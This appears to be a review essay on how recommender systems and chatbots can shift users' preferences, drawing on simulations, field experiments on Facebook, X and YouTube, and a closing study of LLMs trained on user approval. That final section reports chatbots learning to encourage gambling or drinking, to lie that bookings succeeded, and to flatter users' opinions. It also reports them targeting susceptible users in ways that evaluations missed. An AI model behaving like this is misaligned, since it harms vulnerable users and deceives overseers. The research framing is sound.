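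Suppose the factor is always 1.1, a made-up figure. Showing the strong left-winger 30 left-wing articles would get 0.4 × 30 = 12 clicks on average. Replacing the first with a right-wing article would lose 0.3 clicks but add 0.04 to each of the next 29, or 1.16 in all. Starting with seven right-wing articles would bring the user to the maximum. Those seven would get 0.7 clicks and the remaining 23 left-wing articles would get 17.25, for a total of about 18.

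The trained agent found this strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which let it identify the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. For the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which the user clicked on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whom the rule did not affect, mostly got centrist articles throughout.

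The agent used the same three phases on four users it had not been trained on, including an extreme left-winger who clicked on half of all left-wing articles and 5 percent of the rest. When Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it several times, it learned much the same policy each time.

#### How much the agent gained

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the agent with two simpler recommenders. One always chose sources at random. The other chose at random for the first ten articles, then stuck with the source that had the best click rate. They report that this second, crude recommender earned about as much reward as the trained agent. They find this alarming because training kept producing the policy that polarizes people, even though a similar reward was available without that policy.

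The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the crude rule polarizes people too. About a third of its ten random articles come from the opposing side, and each of them strengthens the user's preference for their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that such a policy may make a few polarizing recommendations by chance, but those few could account for a good part of its reward. A recommender that never showed a partisan an opposing article would better show how much reward is lost by leaving users' preferences alone.

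The researchers found that a standard learning method worked out from clicks alone how to exploit the polarization rule and adapted its approach to each user. The polarization itself is not a finding, because they wrote it into the simulated users. They chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. Large platforms use versions based on neural networks, which lack this guarantee and might settle on a less effective and less harmful policy.

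The rule also represents only part of polarization, because it makes users click more on their own side's articles but never less on the other side's. The agent's strategy depends entirely on this rule. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated feed, seeing an article makes people more interested in its topic, so showing right-wing articles to a left-winger would draw them toward the right. An agent trained there would have no incentive to start with the opposing side's articles.

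### Predicting a shift and penalizing it

In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues sought a way for companies to find out how a new recommender would change users before releasing it. Earlier simulations relied on rules that researchers had written by hand. Carroll and colleagues proposed learning the rules from records of what users had seen and chosen.

The method trains a neural network to predict a user's next choice. The network first estimates what the user will want next, and a fixed formula then turns that estimate into the chance that the user will choose each item on offer. Since the records contain the real choices, training can correct the estimates without observing preferences directly. To test a new recommender, the company has it pick items for a simulated user, uses the network to predict the user's choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats.

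Carroll and colleagues still had to test the method on simulated users, because nobody knows real people's true preferences. They represented each user's taste as a point on a circle. The users drift toward tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, while giving some weight to the tastes they already have. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory of chosen preferences, and the drift resembles the adaptive preferences that Elster described. Users also choose more consistently at two points on the circle, which makes them easier to serve there.

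A recommender trained by reinforcement learning with a long horizon drove nearly everyone to one of those points. A myopic recommender pushed people the same way, but less strongly. When the feed was random, people drifted toward the other point.

#### Safe shifts

To prevent bad shifts without having to say which ones are bad, Carroll and colleagues list a few *safe shifts* and treat anything far from them as suspect. Safe shifts are changes that the designer trusts not to be especially harmful. Their first candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences. The second is how preferences would develop under a random feed, which they use as a stand-in for having no recommender.

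They measure distance by estimating how engaging the items a user chose would have been to the same user with the safe preferences. If a feed has turned someone who loved cooking into someone obsessed with politics, the political videos score highly under the new preferences and poorly under the old ones. The difference between the scores shows how far the feed has moved the user.

The penalized objective adds the three scores together:

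score = engagement by current preferences + ν<sub>1</sub> × engagement by initial preferences + ν<sub>2</sub> × engagement by random-feed preferences

The weights ν<sub>1</sub> and ν<sub>2</sub> set how much the safe shifts matter, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally. In terms of the eight objectives compared earlier, this combines real-time reward, initial reward and a form of natural-shift reward. A system can no longer score highly by satisfying only the preferences it has induced in the user.

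| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that looked only at engagement would choose unpenalized reinforcement learning, which scored 7.49 to the myopic recommender's 5.71. But the items users chose under it scored −0.08 when judged by what those users wanted at the start. Adding the penalty raised that score to 6.21.

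Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but 5.28 is about 30 percent below 7.49 and also below the plain myopic recommender's score. Few companies would willingly accept that loss. The improvement in the other two columns is partly guaranteed, because the penalized recommender was trained on the measures those columns report. The results show that a recommender can satisfy these measures and still keep people fairly engaged, but not whether the measures capture what is wrong with a shift.

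#### Relying on the learned model

Those figures come from training with direct access to the simulated users. A company would have to train and test on the learned model instead, so Carroll and colleagues tried that too, using 7,500 histories of ten choices each. The network estimated users' preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules. A penalized recommender trained only on the learned model then scored 5.48 by current preferences and 5.61 by initial ones when tested on the simulated users themselves.

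The learned model was less reliable as a safety check. For the unpenalized recommender trained by reinforcement learning, it estimated scores of 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by random-feed preferences, when the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. This made the most manipulative recommender in the table look considerably safer than it was. The model still ranked the penalized recommenders above the unpenalized ones, which would be enough for a company choosing between two versions, but not for one that wanted to know whether a version was safe to release.

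Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a system trained with reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and that not every real setting will be like this. They also expect real people to change in more complicated ways, for example through their beliefs about the world, and a system would need much more data to learn these.

### Shifts that nothing is aiming for

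The recommenders above either planned ahead or went through an outer process that selected them for their results. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) studies one that does neither. It is a bandit algorithm of a kind that companies use to recommend news and music, designed on the assumption that each user's tastes are fixed and only need to be discovered. In the simulation, however, each recommendation shifts the user's tastes slightly toward the recommended item. This effect weakens over time as tastes settle.

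Lankireddy and colleagues approximated the average behavior of the algorithm and user with a set of linked equations and worked out where both end up. The result depends on a setting, *a*, that controls how strongly the algorithm favors items it estimates the user likes. If *a* is zero, the algorithm recommends at random, and every user's tastes move to the average of all the items, wherever they began. If *a* is very large, the algorithm keeps recommending whatever first seemed to suit the user, who comes to prefer that item to all others.

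The change between these outcomes can be abrupt. In an example with three items and three different starting points, all the users ended up with the same taste when *a* was 7, but when *a* was 8, their final tastes depended on where they had started. An engineer who made such a small adjustment to get a few more clicks would have no reason to expect a different kind of outcome for users.

The algorithm wrongly assumes that users' tastes are fixed, but its estimates and their real tastes still converge. A company that checked the algorithm's predictions against users' behavior would find them excellent, and could easily conclude that the recommender had learned what people liked all along.

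When many people share one algorithm, they influence each other through it. In one simulation, two users had nearly identical profiles but different tastes. When one of them made only 2 percent of all visits, the algorithm had too little data to tell them apart. It gave that user the other's recommendations, and their tastes became the same. When both visited often, the algorithm learned the difference and their tastes diverged.

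In a simulation by Lankireddy and colleagues, 100 users started with random tastes, and about 70 came to share a favorite item. The researchers then described the users to the algorithm in a way that, according to their theory, allows it to learn everyone's tastes correctly, however many users there are. With this description, all 100 users ended up with the same favorite. The researchers suggest that the users' tastes became easier to learn because they became alike.

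No part of this system gains anything by changing users on purpose, so removing an incentive would not help. In this system, a random feed erases every difference between users, which also casts doubt on Carroll and colleagues' use of a random feed as the standard for natural change.

### Users who push back

In all these simulations, users respond to the feed without noticing what it does to them. Real people sometimes notice, and take a break or refuse to click. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models opinions on a scale from −1, against some proposal, to +1, in favor. A user who clicks on everything ends up at

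final opinion = η × original opinion + (1 − η) × recommended opinion

where η (eta) measures how firmly the user holds on to the original view. Someone who starts at −1, sees only articles at +1 and has an η of 0.4 ends up at −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, mildly in favor. If the same person gradually uses the platform less, their opinion drifts all the way back to −1. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) places such users in a social network, where they sometimes ignore recommendations in order to protect their original preferences, and compares their strategies by how far opinions drift and how much the users get out of the platform.

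The return to −1 relies on the assumption that the user has an innate opinion, which the feed can cover up but not replace. Alice could not protect herself this way if her assistant had changed what she would go back to.

A user can also try to train the algorithm instead of leaving. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* treats this as a game in which users choose how to behave and the algorithm responds in whatever way gets the most engagement. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer, and listens for a long time once the singer comes on. The platform therefore plays the singer unless the listener often refuses.

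Refusing means going without music for the moment. When other users' behavior gives the platform a strong enough reason to recommend the singer, refusing is worthwhile only if

effective horizon > value of calm music ÷ (value of calm music − value of the singer)

The effective horizon is roughly how many recommendations ahead the listener takes into account. With made-up values of 10 for calm music and 8 for the singer, the horizon has to be more than 5 for the listener to steer the algorithm. If the singer is worth 9, it has to be more than 10. Steering takes the most patience when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one. A listener who is not patient enough plays the singer every time, and the algorithm keeps recommending the singer.

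A button for showing disinterest can help, even if pressing it is a nuisance. Suppose pressing it loses the listener 1 point and the singer holds the listener's attention twice as long as calm music does. The horizon needed with values of 10 and 8 then falls from 5 to 3.5, because the listener can sometimes enjoy the singer and still signal disinterest. The signal has to carry some penalty for the listener in this model, but the penalty can be small.

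The model assumes that the platform knows how its users behave strategically and that their interests stay fixed throughout a session. It therefore covers a listener who gives in, but not one who gives in so often that calm music loses its appeal. In a setting like Lankireddy and colleagues', giving in would lead to that loss of appeal.

Strategic users also make it harder to learn from records. Carroll and colleagues' method assumes that choices reflect what people want at the time. A listener who skips a favorite singer to influence later recommendations would appear in the records to have stopped liking the singer.

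### Simulated users made from language models

Krueger and colleagues' guessing game disproves the claim that a system won't change its data as long as it is scored only on present results. Lankireddy and colleagues' bandit disproves the claim that users are safe as long as no system plans to change them. Neither simulation shows how much a real feed changes its users, because the researchers chose how quickly the simulated users change. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) contrasts simulations with online experiments. The experiments observe real behavior, but platforms restrict them and they tend to be short. Simulations can run for any length of time and explore what would have happened under other conditions, but their assumptions may not hold in the real world.

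Some researchers now hope to avoid hand-written rules by having language models play the users. In an experiment with *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users scrolled through a feed that offered only action and horror films, and rated 500 randomly chosen films along the way. They came to rate action and horror higher, mainly after more than 20 pages, and very different genres lower. *SimUSER* presents this as a sign of realism, because people also tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and calls for further validation. The result is weak evidence about how tastes change, because a language model with pages of action films in its recent history might favor them simply by continuing patterns in its text.

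*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) tries to keep such users anchored. Each has a base profile, which a language model writes from a real person's past behavior, and a second profile that changes as recommendations come in. How far users can drift depends partly on how much weight the language model gives each profile. That weighting is also a choice about how people change, though it is less visible than a number in an equation.

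Language models that simulate users can also mix up traits that researchers meant to keep separate. Simulators often give each user preferences and a separate activity level, which should affect only how long the user browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that the activity level also affects what simulated users appear to like, and that this distorts evaluations based on their satisfaction. A researcher could mistake this distortion for an effect of the recommender.

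These errors matter more when developers use simulated users for training as well as research. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) learns a model of how individual users respond to recommendations, freezes it, and uses its predictions as the reward for training a recommender. If such a model captures how exposure changes people, a recommender with a long horizon can learn to exploit that change before it interacts with real users. If the model misses the effect, a developer who tests the recommender on the same model will see no shift, even if the recommender later shifts real users.

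## Evidence from recommender systems used by real people

Simulated users change in whatever way a researcher programs them to, but with real people, researchers have to find out whether recommenders change what users want or believe. If they do, researchers have to find out separately whether this happens because changing people raises the recommenders' score. Newspapers, for example, change people without having learned to, and so does the bandit algorithm that Lankireddy and colleagues analyzed, which shifts its users' tastes even though its design assumes that tastes stay fixed.

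Almost all the research on real people is about whether they change. Much less is known about why.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many recommenders show users a prediction of how much they will like an item. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether such predictions affect how much people say they like the item. In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some read beforehand that a recommender expected them to rate it 4.5 out of 5, and others that it expected 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. The average rating was 3.48 among people who saw the high number, 2.78 among those who saw the low one, and 3.22 among those who saw no prediction. The gap between the high and low groups was 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

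In the second experiment, a working recommender picked a show for each of 197 people, and the researchers raised or lowered the displayed prediction by 1.5 points for some of them. People shown a raised prediction rated the show an average of 0.40 points above the system's real prediction, and those shown a lowered one rated it 0.12 points below. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each point the researchers added to or subtracted from a prediction moved the rating about a third of a point in the same direction.

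These people's tastes probably did not change. The sitcom prediction had about the same effect when people saw it only after the episode ended, so it probably affected their choice of rating more than their enjoyment of the episode. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers described the recommender as an early version still in testing. People seem to have used the prediction as evidence about their own reaction, and discounted it when the source looked unreliable. The experiments did not test whether anyone became more likely to choose a sitcom the following week.

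The effect still matters for a system that learns from ratings. Suppose a recommender predicts 4.5 for a show that the viewer would otherwise have rated 3. If the viewer moves a third of the way toward the prediction and gives a 3.5, the system's measured error is 1 point instead of 1.5. A recommender scored by the ratings it receives could also gain by displaying inflated predictions. But the researchers chose the inflated numbers themselves, so the experiments show only that this gain is possible, not that any recommender has learned to inflate its predictions to get it.

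### What Twitter's ranking put at the top

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports an audit of Twitter's algorithm in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

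Tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than tweets shown in chronological order, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24. People also said they felt worse about those opponents after reading the algorithm's selection than after reading the chronological tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

The comparison holds constant whom each person follows, so the algorithm caused the difference in what people saw. But users reported how each tweet made them feel just after reading it. A tweet can annoy someone without lowering their opinion of the other party for long, so the audit is weak evidence of lasting change.

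### Changing people's feeds for weeks or months

Researchers have looked for lasting change by altering people's feeds and surveying them later. The largest group of such experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, recruited nearly 200,000 volunteers and surveyed them five times between August and December, according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*.

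*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which some users got a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months. They used the platforms less and saw a noticeably different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and feelings toward the other party did not detectably change.

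Two more experiments reduced or removed particular kinds of content. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports an experiment that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but none of the eight attitudes the researchers measured, including belief in false claims, changed detectably. In the other experiment, summarized by Princeton SPIA (2023), about 23,000 Facebook users had feeds without reshared posts for three months. They saw far less political news, and their attitudes also stayed the same.

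With samples this large, the experiments would probably have detected any substantial effect. They are strong evidence against the idea that switching off a feed algorithm, or filtering what it shows, quickly makes people less polarized. They are weaker evidence of how the algorithm had already affected people, because the volunteers were existing users of these platforms, in many cases for years. Neil Malhotra, who worked on the project, told Stanford GSB that the role of social media in polarization may be overstated, but added, "That doesn't mean that, historically, social media didn't create polarization."

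#### Switching the algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching to an algorithmic feed and of switching away from one. In the summer of 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. About a quarter of the 4,965 American participants were using the chronological feed when the experiment began. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

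For people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm changed several political views. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

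Among people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm, party loyalties and feelings toward the two parties did not change. People who switched the other way showed no significant change in any of these views.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organizations. Among people who had switched to the algorithm, 11.7 percent followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0 percent of those who had not. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so these new follows would keep affecting what people saw after they turned the algorithm off. This could also explain why Meta's users did not change when they lost the algorithm.

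This explanation of Meta's results is plausible but not established. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that the researchers could not measure. Only about 1,200 participants started on that feed, and the confidence intervals for the changes in their views come close to zero. The researchers also relied on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed. Nobody has run the same switching-on experiment on Facebook.

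#### Moving particular posts up or down

Other researchers have reordered people's feeds without a platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension and a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. The experiment changed the feeds of 1,256 people for a week during the 2024 election campaign.

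People rated their feelings toward the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. This comparison could mislead, because the long-term rise has persisted, but a two-degree change after a week might not last. They took their last measurement the day after the experiment ended. People's anger and sadness also changed while they were scrolling, but not in the survey at the end.

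In a much longer experiment, which came out of a competition called the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, researchers tested five alternative algorithms on the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 election. Stafford lists the algorithms in *Another algorithm is possible*. One added news from factual and ideologically diverse sources, another replaced political content with posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and a third looked for posts that contradict stereotypes about each party. The other two promoted posts that people on both sides endorse, and one of these also removed toxic content. On average, the new algorithms reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 degrees.

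Six months of better feeds therefore had no larger effect than one week without hostile posts. The two experiments changed feeds in different ways, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to doubt that small weekly effects add up over time.

#### Video recommendations

Commentators have often accused YouTube of leading viewers toward extreme videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in four experiments with 8,883 people on a website that resembled YouTube. In the first three, people watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video in the balanced version, compared with three in the slanted version.

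The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their views. Liu and colleagues measured views on each issue on a scale from 0, most liberal, to 1, most conservative. They could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Both exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos and still found no substantial effect.

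They also found that YouTube's real recommendations did not grow more extreme. After an extreme video, the next suggestions tended to be slightly more moderate. But they collected the data after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 in response to criticism, and they note that earlier versions could have behaved differently.

### Slow shifts, and the difference between attitudes and tastes

Sessions in Liu and colleagues' experiments averaged 23 minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that each session moves a viewer by 0.002 on the scale the researchers used. An experiment of this size would not detect that effect, but a hundred sessions would move the viewer by 0.2 if the effects added up. If each effect faded within a day, a hundred sessions spread over a year would leave the viewer about where they started. A one-session experiment can't show whether the effects accumulate or fade. Liu and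 colleagues defend their design by pointing out that shorter exposures often have measurable effects, and that videos averaging 52 seconds have changed people's views on immigration and welfare. This is a fair answer to the claim that YouTube radicalizes people quickly, but not to the claim that it does so over years.

Experiments on individual users also miss changes that affect everyone. If angry posts get more attention, people may learn to write angrier posts, which then appear in chronological feeds too. A comparison between two feeds would not capture this effect because both groups would see the angrier posts.

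These experiments are also a poor test of Russell's worry because they mostly measured people's views of parties, policies and public figures. Russell was concerned that feeds would change what people want to watch and read, making their clicks easier to predict or their preferences easier to satisfy. A feed could make someone much more interested in political quarrels without changing their view of either party, and it could change their view of the minimum wage while their taste in videos stayed the same.

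People's choices are closer to their tastes, but they are hard to interpret. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, conservatives who got slanted recommendations chose conservative videos 12 percentage points more often than conservatives who got balanced recommendations. But more of their options were conservative, so choosing at random would have produced about the same increase. For liberals, the increase was only 6 points. These differences are therefore not evidence that people's tastes had changed.

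Records of real use don't always show whether people's preferences changed. A 2014 study by Nguyen and others, cited by Lankireddy and colleagues, found that a film recommender offered its users a narrower range over time. The users' tastes may have narrowed, or the system may have gradually learned tastes that were already narrow. The follows that Gauthier and colleagues recorded are probably the best field evidence of a change in what people want to see, because they resulted from random assignment and were users' own choices. Even so, someone might follow an account only because they had just discovered it, which would be closer to what Russell calls preference update than to preference change.

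A company could measure tastes directly by randomly keeping some users off its recommendation algorithm for a year, then offering them and its ordinary users the same set of videos. If the two groups chose differently, the algorithm probably changed what people wanted. No published experiment has done this on a major platform for that long.

### Whether changing people raises the score

If a feed changes people because doing so increases engagement, then feeds that change people more should get more engagement, other things equal. The field experiments measured both engagement and changes in people, although none was designed to test this prediction.

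| Change to the feed | Effect on political attitudes | Effect on use of the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, algorithm to chronological (Guess and colleagues) | None detected | Fell |
| X, chronological to algorithm (Gauthier and colleagues) | More conservative on several issues | Rose by 0.14 standard deviations |
| X, algorithm to chronological (Gauthier and colleagues) | None detected | Fell slightly, not statistically significant |
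| X, more or fewer hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | About 2 degrees colder or warmer toward the other party | None detected |
| Facebook, X and Reddit, Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Slightly less hostility between parties | Down by less than half a minute a day on Facebook and Reddit, up by a third of a minute on X |

There is no consistent relationship between changes in people's political attitudes and changes in how much they use a platform. On Facebook and Instagram, use fell while attitudes stayed the same. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, attitudes changed while use did not. They also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, though political posts in general got more than other posts. In the one case where attitudes shifted and use rose, on X, the algorithm also showed people posts that were more popular, averaging about 13,000 likes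 compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. People may have used X more because they liked those posts, regardless of any change in their politics.

This is some evidence against the idea that platforms profit from making people hostile, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that recommenders have an incentive to change users' preferences. Piccardi and colleagues chose which posts to add themselves. A recommender optimizing for clicks would favor whichever changes in users increase clicks, and these might have nothing to do with party politics. The increase might also take longer than a week to appear.

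#### What companies have said about long horizons

A recommender is more likely to learn to change people if it is rewarded in training for what they do later. Carroll and colleagues reported in 2022 that YouTube, Meta and others had led work on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, with significant gains in real products. In 2019, Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described such a system, which they had tested live on YouTube, where it chose among millions of videos. They trained it by crediting each recommendation with what the user did over the next four to ten hours.

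With a horizon of several hours, the system can learn that one video tends to start a long evening of watching. That horizon is too short to credit a recommendation directly for making someone a devoted fan of conspiracy theories months later. But A/B tests that run for days or weeks can still favor a version of the system whose effects on users take longer to appear.

These accounts show that companies have trained some recommenders under conditions that could create an incentive to change users, but not that the recommenders acted on it. The system could have produced the same reported gains by getting better at finding videos that people already wanted, or by learning to avoid the clickbait that drives them away.

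#### Why outsiders have not found a learned strategy

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Experiments since then have measured some influence, but no outside study has isolated a case of a recommender learning to change users because doing so increased its reward.

The available methods are poorly suited to detecting an incentive to change users' preferences. Replacing an algorithm with a chronological feed changes many things at once, so it can't show which of them the algorithm had learned to use, or why. Reranking a feed with a browser extension tests the effects of the researchers' ranking rule, not the platform's algorithm. An audit can find angry tweets at the top of a feed, but a myopic system that only predicts the next click might put them there too. Liu and colleagues point out that academics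 can't observe how these algorithms work inside, and Gauthier and colleagues add that a platform can change its algorithm during an experiment without telling anyone.

A recommender whose strategy is to change users could give up immediate clicks to do so. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the agent showed partisans articles that they rarely clicked on, because this made them click more later. The same pattern in a real feed would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, since companies also show people items they are unlikely to click on to learn about their tastes or to add variety.

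A company could get better evidence by training two versions of the same recommender, one scored on immediate clicks and the other on clicks over several months, and randomly assigning users to them. It could then test whether the long-term version changed people's tastes more and whether its extra clicks depended on those changes. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they can't choose what a platform's algorithm learns from.

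### Ranking by what people say they want

Some platforms have tried to reduce their dependence on clicks by asking users about individual posts, with questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" At a workshop cited in the Twitter audit, 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many platforms train models to predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that doing so can keep more users on the platform. Ranking still depends mostly on engagement, partly because people click far more often than they answer surveys.

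Twitter's own tests had found that its algorithm kept people on the platform longer than a chronological feed did. But users in the audit said they wanted to see the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones (by 0.18 standard deviations).

The researchers then simulated a feed that ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter's algorithm had picked, almost entirely because the new ranking removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The simulation shows that people's considered answers can favor a one-sided feed, but with so few tweets to choose from, it may understate what a real platform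 could do, since a platform might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

Surveys can reveal the difference between what people click on and what they would choose after a moment's thought, but they do not by themselves remove the incentive to change people, because Bob, once influenced, would sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories. A myopic system that ranks each post by his predicted survey rating today has no incentive to change his ratings next month, but a system trained to maximize his ratings over a year does have that incentive, just as it would if it were trained on clicks.

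Survey answers may be easier to influence than viewing habits. Adomavicius and colleagues raised people's ratings of a show just by displaying a higher number. A platform's satisfaction scores could rise for the same reason if it put an encouraging label beside a video and then asked people how much they liked it.

A company might keep surveys out of the training objective and use them only to check the results. This helps as long as the company does not also use the surveys to choose what to launch. If it tests twenty versions of its feed and launches the one with the most satisfied users, it is selecting for satisfaction, and a version can score highest by making its users easier to please. The survey would also reach only people still using the feed, so it would miss those who disliked it enough to leave.

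## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Many chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. These ratings appeal to developers as training data because they are free and come from the people the chatbot is meant to serve. But they have the same weakness as Alice's evening ratings, because users judge a reply only after it has affected them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns from such ratings when some users reward bad behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and trained the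 chatbot to write more like the first group and less like the second. They repeated the process with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What earns a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge to gamble, drink, steal or the like | Encouragement | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, which the booking tool always fails to buy | No mention of the failure | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
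| Advice | Doubt about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Replies that come after the user has tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agreement | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

The original model already tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave bad advice, but otherwise behaved well. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed it too.

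### Singling out the susceptible users

Many people with a gambling problem would prefer honest help to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users in the therapy setting into two groups. One group, described in background notes as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The other, described as independent, rewarded good advice.

Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could do this by using other differences between the groups, even when the notes did not call anyone gullible.

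A small minority of users is enough because the chatbot is trained to maximize its total approval. If it had to treat everyone alike, it would do best by giving honest advice, which 98 users in 100 reward. But if it can tell users apart, it gets the most approval by giving each group what that group rewards. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply.

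Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. The model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (excessive agreement or flattery). Those tests did not contain the cues that set off the harmful replies.

### Exploiting a wish and changing a choice

In most of these settings, the chatbot did not need to change what anyone wanted. The therapy users already wanted to gamble or drink, and the political users already held their opinions. The person trying to book a ticket came away with a false belief but still wanted the ticket. Williams and colleagues call this *feedback gaming*, which means getting good ratings by exploiting flaws in how people rate. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing someone's values.

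The advice setting is closer to Alice's case, because these users had not made up their minds and the chatbot changed what they did. A language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead after reading the reply. If the user went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which raised their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot therefore earned higher ratings by bringing about the state in which the user judged it, much as a system can under final reward.

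Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is the least realistic of the four settings, because they decided in advance that the harmful choice would turn out pleasantly. It also shows a change in behavior more clearly than a change in preferences. Someone who tries smoking after hearing only about its pleasures may still want the same things as before but be wrong about how to get them.

The experiments also did not test slow influence, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but they have not shown this.

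### Remedies that made the problem harder to see

Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the chatbot still encouraged harmful habits in the therapy setting almost as much as before. Yet its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

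They also had another language model discard harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and instead learned to discourage people from buying them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users might never suspect such a remark, though they would eventually discover that a ticket did not exist.

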